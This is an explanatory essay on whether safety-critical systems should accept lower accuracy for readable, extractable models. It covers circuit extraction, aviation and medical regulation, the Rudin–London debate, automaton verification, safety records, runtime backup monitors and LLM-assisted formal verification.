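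An experiment that did both could start by measuring the compute multiplier in a fair comparison of sparse and dense language models, and keep pairs of models with equal loss. Researchers would choose the tasks before looking at any circuits. They would then extract circuits that reproduce each model's own predictions, holding normalization at the full model's values.

The researchers would then test each circuit by disabling random and adversarially chosen subsets of the units outside it. Some test inputs should differ in kind from those used for extraction, such as sentences with two names of the same gender. For each model, the researchers would keep the smallest circuit that matched the full model on, say, 90% of these tests. The sizes of these circuits would show how much a person has to read to get an equally faithful account of each model.

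Checks on the extraction method should confirm that it finds no circuit for a nonsense task and recovers the known program from a compiled transformer. A sparse model might also solve a task differently from its dense partner. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) provide a test of whether two models use the same algorithm. They calibrated it on six hand-written algorithms for one task, with 100 transformers for each.

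Suppose the sparse model needs 100 times as much compute as the dense model, and its circuits have 100 connections where the dense model's have 1,600. If the circuits needed 500 and 8,000 connections to pass the strict tests, a person would still have only one-sixteenth as much to read in the sparse model, but if they needed 6,000 and 8,000, the extra compute would reduce the reading by only a quarter.

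## Whether safety-critical systems should accept the cost

Regulators already decide what evidence a safety-critical system needs. The main regulations for aircraft, medical devices and high-risk AI in Europe all require some explanation, testing and traceability, but none requires a network whose behavior can be extracted as rules.

### What regulators require

Developers of conventional aircraft software link each piece of code to a written requirement and show that tests exercise it. The weights of a trained network don't correspond to requirements in this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed guidance on "learning assurance", which applies similar discipline to the data and the training process. In a 2026 paper for other aviation authorities, EASA calls for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions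 it is intended for. It uses "explainability" to mean the information users and authorities need to understand the system's purpose and limits.

EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that the amount of assurance required depends on how much authority the AI has and how much a failure would affect safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

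Medical-device regulators rely mainly on evidence of performance. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor interpreting them. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. US law does favor readable software in one case. It exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but not software that analyzes medical images.

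The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates in July 2026. The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| Rules | Explanation | Testing | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's approach to aviation | Intended function and limits | Safety and robustness within the declared domain | Requirements, training data and versions |
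| Medical devices | Intended use and instructions | Clinical or laboratory performance | Design records and changes |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Enough for users to interpret the output | Accuracy, robustness and security | Technical documentation and automatic logs |

The AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A summary of the factors behind a refused loan could meet this requirement without describing the network's computation. Rudin similarly complained that the EU's earlier data-protection law leaves unclear whether an explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

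### The case for readable models

Rudin mainly argues that making a model readable usually doesn't reduce its accuracy, though people often cite her in favor of giving up accuracy for readability. She does accept that it takes extra labor and computing, because experts have to decide what counts as readable in their field and the search for a short, accurate model can be slow. For high-stakes decisions, she considers this a smaller burden than the consequences of a flawed model.

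Her method for finding short rule lists does put an explicit price on readability. It looks for the model that minimizes

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the method removes a rule when doing so lowers training accuracy by at most one percentage point. An analyst who especially values short lists can choose a larger λ.

Rudin also argues that opaque models do worse in use than in tests. The COMPAS score needs more than 130 inputs, many of which people enter by hand. If each input has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. Researchers found that a network for reading X-rays was using the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Such a network can do well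 in a test at one hospital and fail when the equipment changes.

Rudin proposes forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Neither rule would force anyone to accept lower accuracy, though the second would show how much accuracy a readable model would lose. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further and advises against opaque models in high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary". Rudin concedes that some field may need an opaque model but had not encountered such a case in her own work.

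### What an automaton allows people to check

Readable rules can also allow an exhaustive check. Suppose a controller must never accept a sequence of commands with three 0s in a row, and researchers have extracted a ten-state automaton from it. A program can run this automaton alongside a four-state automaton that detects three 0s in a row, and follow every pair of states they can reach together. There are at most 40 pairs and 80 transitions, and checking them covers sequences of every length, which testing individual sequences can't do.

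Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, proposed using automata to verify networks. The same group had extracted automata from second-order networks, and they again used the Tomita grammars. They looked for small changes to a string that change the network's answer but not the correct one. For example, one grammar accepts any string without three 0s in a row, so a network that accepts 110110 but rejects 111110 has made an error.

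One study tested five types of network on three of seven grammars. It left out the other four because almost any one-symbol change to a valid string in them makes it invalid, so there is little to test. Each of 30 trials started with 100 valid and 100 invalid strings of 200 symbols that the network had classified correctly, then tried strings one edit away. No edit made the second-order or multiplicative-integration networks misclassify a string. LSTMs withstood the test on 96% to 100% of strings, depending on the grammar. The simple additive network had learned short strings well, but on one grammar it withstood the test on only 4% of the long valid strings.

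The result favors the architectures that also yield the best automata, but it does not prove that they are safe. Wang and colleagues tested a sample of strings and judged the answers with the known correct automaton, which a developer would not normally have. They suggest using an extracted automaton instead, but another of their experiments shows that an extracted automaton can misrepresent its network. After they flipped the labels of four training strings, a multiplicative-integration network was still about 99% accurate, but the automaton extracted from it agreed with it on only 40% of test strings. Dividing the network's states into more clusters improved the agreement.

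A proof about an automaton applies to the network only if the two agree on every string. A developer who checked the automaton that made no errors on 200-symbol strings, for instance, would have certified a network that failed on nearly all of them. Developers can avoid this by running the automaton instead of the network. The proof then covers the system in use, but they lose whatever accuracy the automaton lacks.

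### The case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite case for medicine in 2019, calling a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". A less accurate system misses more disease or sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests, so choosing it for its readability harms patients unless some other benefit makes up for this. For example, if 1,000 people in a screening program have a disease, a readable system that detects 90% of them misses 30 more than an opaque one that detects 93%.

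He also points out that medicine doesn't usually insist on knowing why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Relying on plausible explanations has even harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because the prevailing theory implied that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was false.

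London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to explain why it will stand. Doctors' knowledge of causes is much patchier, so he thinks trust in medical AI should rest on testing. He would have regulators treat a system somewhat like a drug, approving it for a specific task, comparing it with standard care in a trial that measures patients' health, and continuing to check its accuracy afterwards. Because his argument depends on gaps in causal knowledge, it is weaker in fields where theory is reliable, which include much of aviation.

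### A disagreement about asthma

Both sides discuss a study from the 1990s in which researchers predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was among the most accurate models. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died. The researchers rejected the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern in a form they couldn't read.

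Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a readable model of the same type as the Explainable Boosting Machine. They could see the effect the model assigned to asthma on a graph and correct it. As Rudin would expect, the model was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with.

London replies that the original prediction was correct about who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. He adds that readable models can encourage this mistake, because people who see an association are tempted to treat it as a cause. Someone who read the asthma rule without knowing how hospitals treat asthma might conclude that patients with asthma were safe.

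He is right about the source of the error, but reading the rule still had an advantage. It exposed the problem before any patients with asthma received less care under the triage policy, whereas a trial could have exposed it only afterward.

Other philosophers of medicine argue that doctors may make better decisions with a less accurate system that they can interpret, so preferring the more accurate opaque system could itself be the "lethal prejudice" London describes. A trial can settle such cases by London's own standard, since it can compare patients' health under both systems. The remaining disagreement is over failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a trial.

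### What a good safety record can and cannot show

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of assurance from outcomes. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. People can see the value of this without reading the cars' networks. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have 18. A readable system with twice Waymo's crash rate would have 36, which is still far fewer than human drivers but 18 more than Waymo.

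The record is less informative about rarer events such as deaths. US drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have about three in 270 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have one death or none over that distance about 17% of the time. A low count would therefore be weak evidence that the fleet causes fewer deaths than average drivers do.

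In aviation, testing alone can't demonstrate the required failure rates. Designers of large airliners aim for catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for N hours without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/N per hour. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for about 340 years. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on analysis of the design.

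A safety record is also weak evidence of how a system will behave in conditions unlike those it has already faced. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but nobody could have predicted this behavior from the cars' low rate of injury crashes. Software updates cause a similar problem, because miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

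Readable rules might reveal some of these problems before anything goes wrong, but not all. A car could have a clear rule against entering a closed lane and still enter one because its cameras did not detect the closure.

### A break-even calculation

Whether to accept a less accurate readable system depends on how many more errors it makes and how likely its readers are to find a serious hidden flaw. In a hypothetical example, a readable system makes 5,000 more errors a year than an opaque one, and each error causes one unit of harm. The opaque system has a 2% chance each year of a hidden failure that causes 500,000 units of harm. The readable system starts with the same kind of flaw, but people who read its rules would find and fix it 60% of the time.

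| Item | Calculation | Units per year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors of the readable system | 5,000 × 1 | 5,000 |
| Expected loss from the hidden failure | 2% × 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss that reading prevents | 60% × 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Net saving from the readable system | 6,000 − 5,000 | 1,000 |

In general, accepting the cost is worthwhile if

p × F × d > E

where p is the yearly chance of the hidden failure, F is its cost, d is the chance that reading catches it, and E is the yearly cost of the additional errors. With these numbers the two sides are equal when d is 50%. If readers catch fewer than half of the failures, the opaque system is the better choice.

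The detection rate should include only flaws that ordinary tests would miss. If better testing of the opaque system cut its yearly chance of failure from 2% to 1%, reading would prevent a loss of 3,000 units instead of 6,000, and the readable system would no longer be worth its additional errors. Unfaithful rules also lower d, since a reader can't find a flaw the rules leave out. The doubts about pruned circuits therefore directly affect the result.

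Developers can measure the extra errors fairly well, but they are guessing at the probability of a hidden failure and the chance d that a reader would catch it. They could estimate d by planting known flaws in test systems and counting how many a reader finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

Averages also leave out how people feel about disasters. In the example, the opaque system has about an 18% chance of at least one hidden failure in ten years, compared with about 8% for the readable one. A regulator might accept a somewhat higher average loss to reduce that risk, especially if the failure could not be undone. But the readable system's extra errors also harm people, and they happen every year.

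### A readable backup

Developers can combine an opaque controller with a readable one. The opaque controller runs the system most of the time, and a simple monitor hands control to the readable backup when it detects danger. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The F-16 fighter has a similar safeguard, with a human pilot in place of the opaque controller. Its automatic collision-avoidance system predicts whether a standard recovery maneuver would still clear the ground and takes over just before it would be too late.

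Suppose a warehouse cart moves at up to 4 meters per second and can brake at 2 meters per second squared. Its stopping distance at full speed is

v² / (2a) = 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 meters

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the cart can move another 0.4 meters between checks. The monitor therefore brakes whenever an obstacle ahead is less than 4.4 meters away. At greater distances, the opaque controller can choose any route. If the obstacles stand still and the sensors and brakes work, the cart can't hit anything in front of it, regardless of what the opaque controller has learned.

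This arrangement reduces capability only while the backup is in control. If the backup is in control 1% of the time and does 20% less useful work, the average loss is 0.2%. The safety argument doesn't depend on extracting anything from the opaque network, so doubts about whether extracted rules match the network's behavior don't affect it.

The monitor depends on accurate sensing and a safe fallback. In a car, another neural network may supply the distance to the obstacle, and if that distance is wrong, the monitor fails. Stopping is safe for a cart but not always for a car on a freeway, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. For a system that gives medical advice, nobody can write down a simple boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

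### Verified software from an opaque model

An opaque language model can also write ordinary software, which people or other programs then check. One way to check it is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that this has historically taken years of expert work. It describes a project with the company Theorem that relied on Anthropic's model Claude and covered 123 open-source libraries.

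The project started with existing fuzz tests, which feed programs many unusual inputs to find crashes. It turned each test's expected result into a mathematical statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the finished proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library.

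The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. That is too much for anyone to read, but the checker rejects any invalid step, so people only need to trust the checker and understand the specification, not Claude's reasoning. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

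Claude wrote the proofs and patches for these libraries, not the libraries themselves. A smaller part of the project is closer to verified generated software. Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, and OpenNET reports that the project applied the verification tool Verus to it.

The guarantees hold only within a model of the computer, here a single-threaded program on a RISC-V chip with a fixed amount of memory. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole program on x86 chips, which are much more widely used. The proof applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

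The specification can also be too weak. For example, a program that ignores its input and exits immediately would satisfy a rule against crashing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a verification company, but their point holds because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification under the stated assumptions.

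This approach avoids much of the trade-off between capability and readability for tasks that a specification can describe. The language model keeps its full capability, and people check the same program that runs, so they don't have to wonder whether it is faithful to the system's behavior. But the approach can't replace a network that recognizes pedestrians, because nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

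### Which systems should accept it

Narrow controllers, such as those for pumps, elevators and traffic signals, should usually be readable. They have few states, and engineers can often write down what the controller must never do. Small automata have lost little or no accuracy on such tasks, and developers can run the extracted rules in place of the network. If an opaque controller saves a lot of energy or time, a readable backup can preserve most of the benefit.

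For decisions based on tables, developers should try a readable model first and measure how far its performance falls short of an opaque model's on their own data, because the gap ranges from nothing to tens of percentage points. Rudin's weaker proposal, a duty to report that gap, would suit regulators. A court has little reason to use an opaque score that predicts arrests no better than three rules. A hospital has a better reason to use an opaque model if it detects a treatable disease noticeably more often than a readable one, but the hospital should first test whether using it improves patients' outcomes.

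Developers of safety-critical perception systems should generally not give up accuracy for extractable rules at present. Rules about pixels are less accurate than ordinary image networks and still hard to read, so using them would add errors for little benefit. Testing under clearly defined conditions and having an independent backup offer better protection. Decisions based on perception can still follow readable rules. For example, a car can use an explicit rule for yielding to pedestrians even if it detects them with an ordinary image network.

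Developers should not build general language models with sparse weights, which require 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, especially since nobody has measured how many dangerous failures the resulting circuits would reveal. Bilinear layers and concept modules add much less overhead and may be worth using for research, but they do not yet produce rules that could support a safety case. When a language model contributes to a safety-critical system, developers can have it write a narrow program, verify that program, and keep the model from controlling the system directly.
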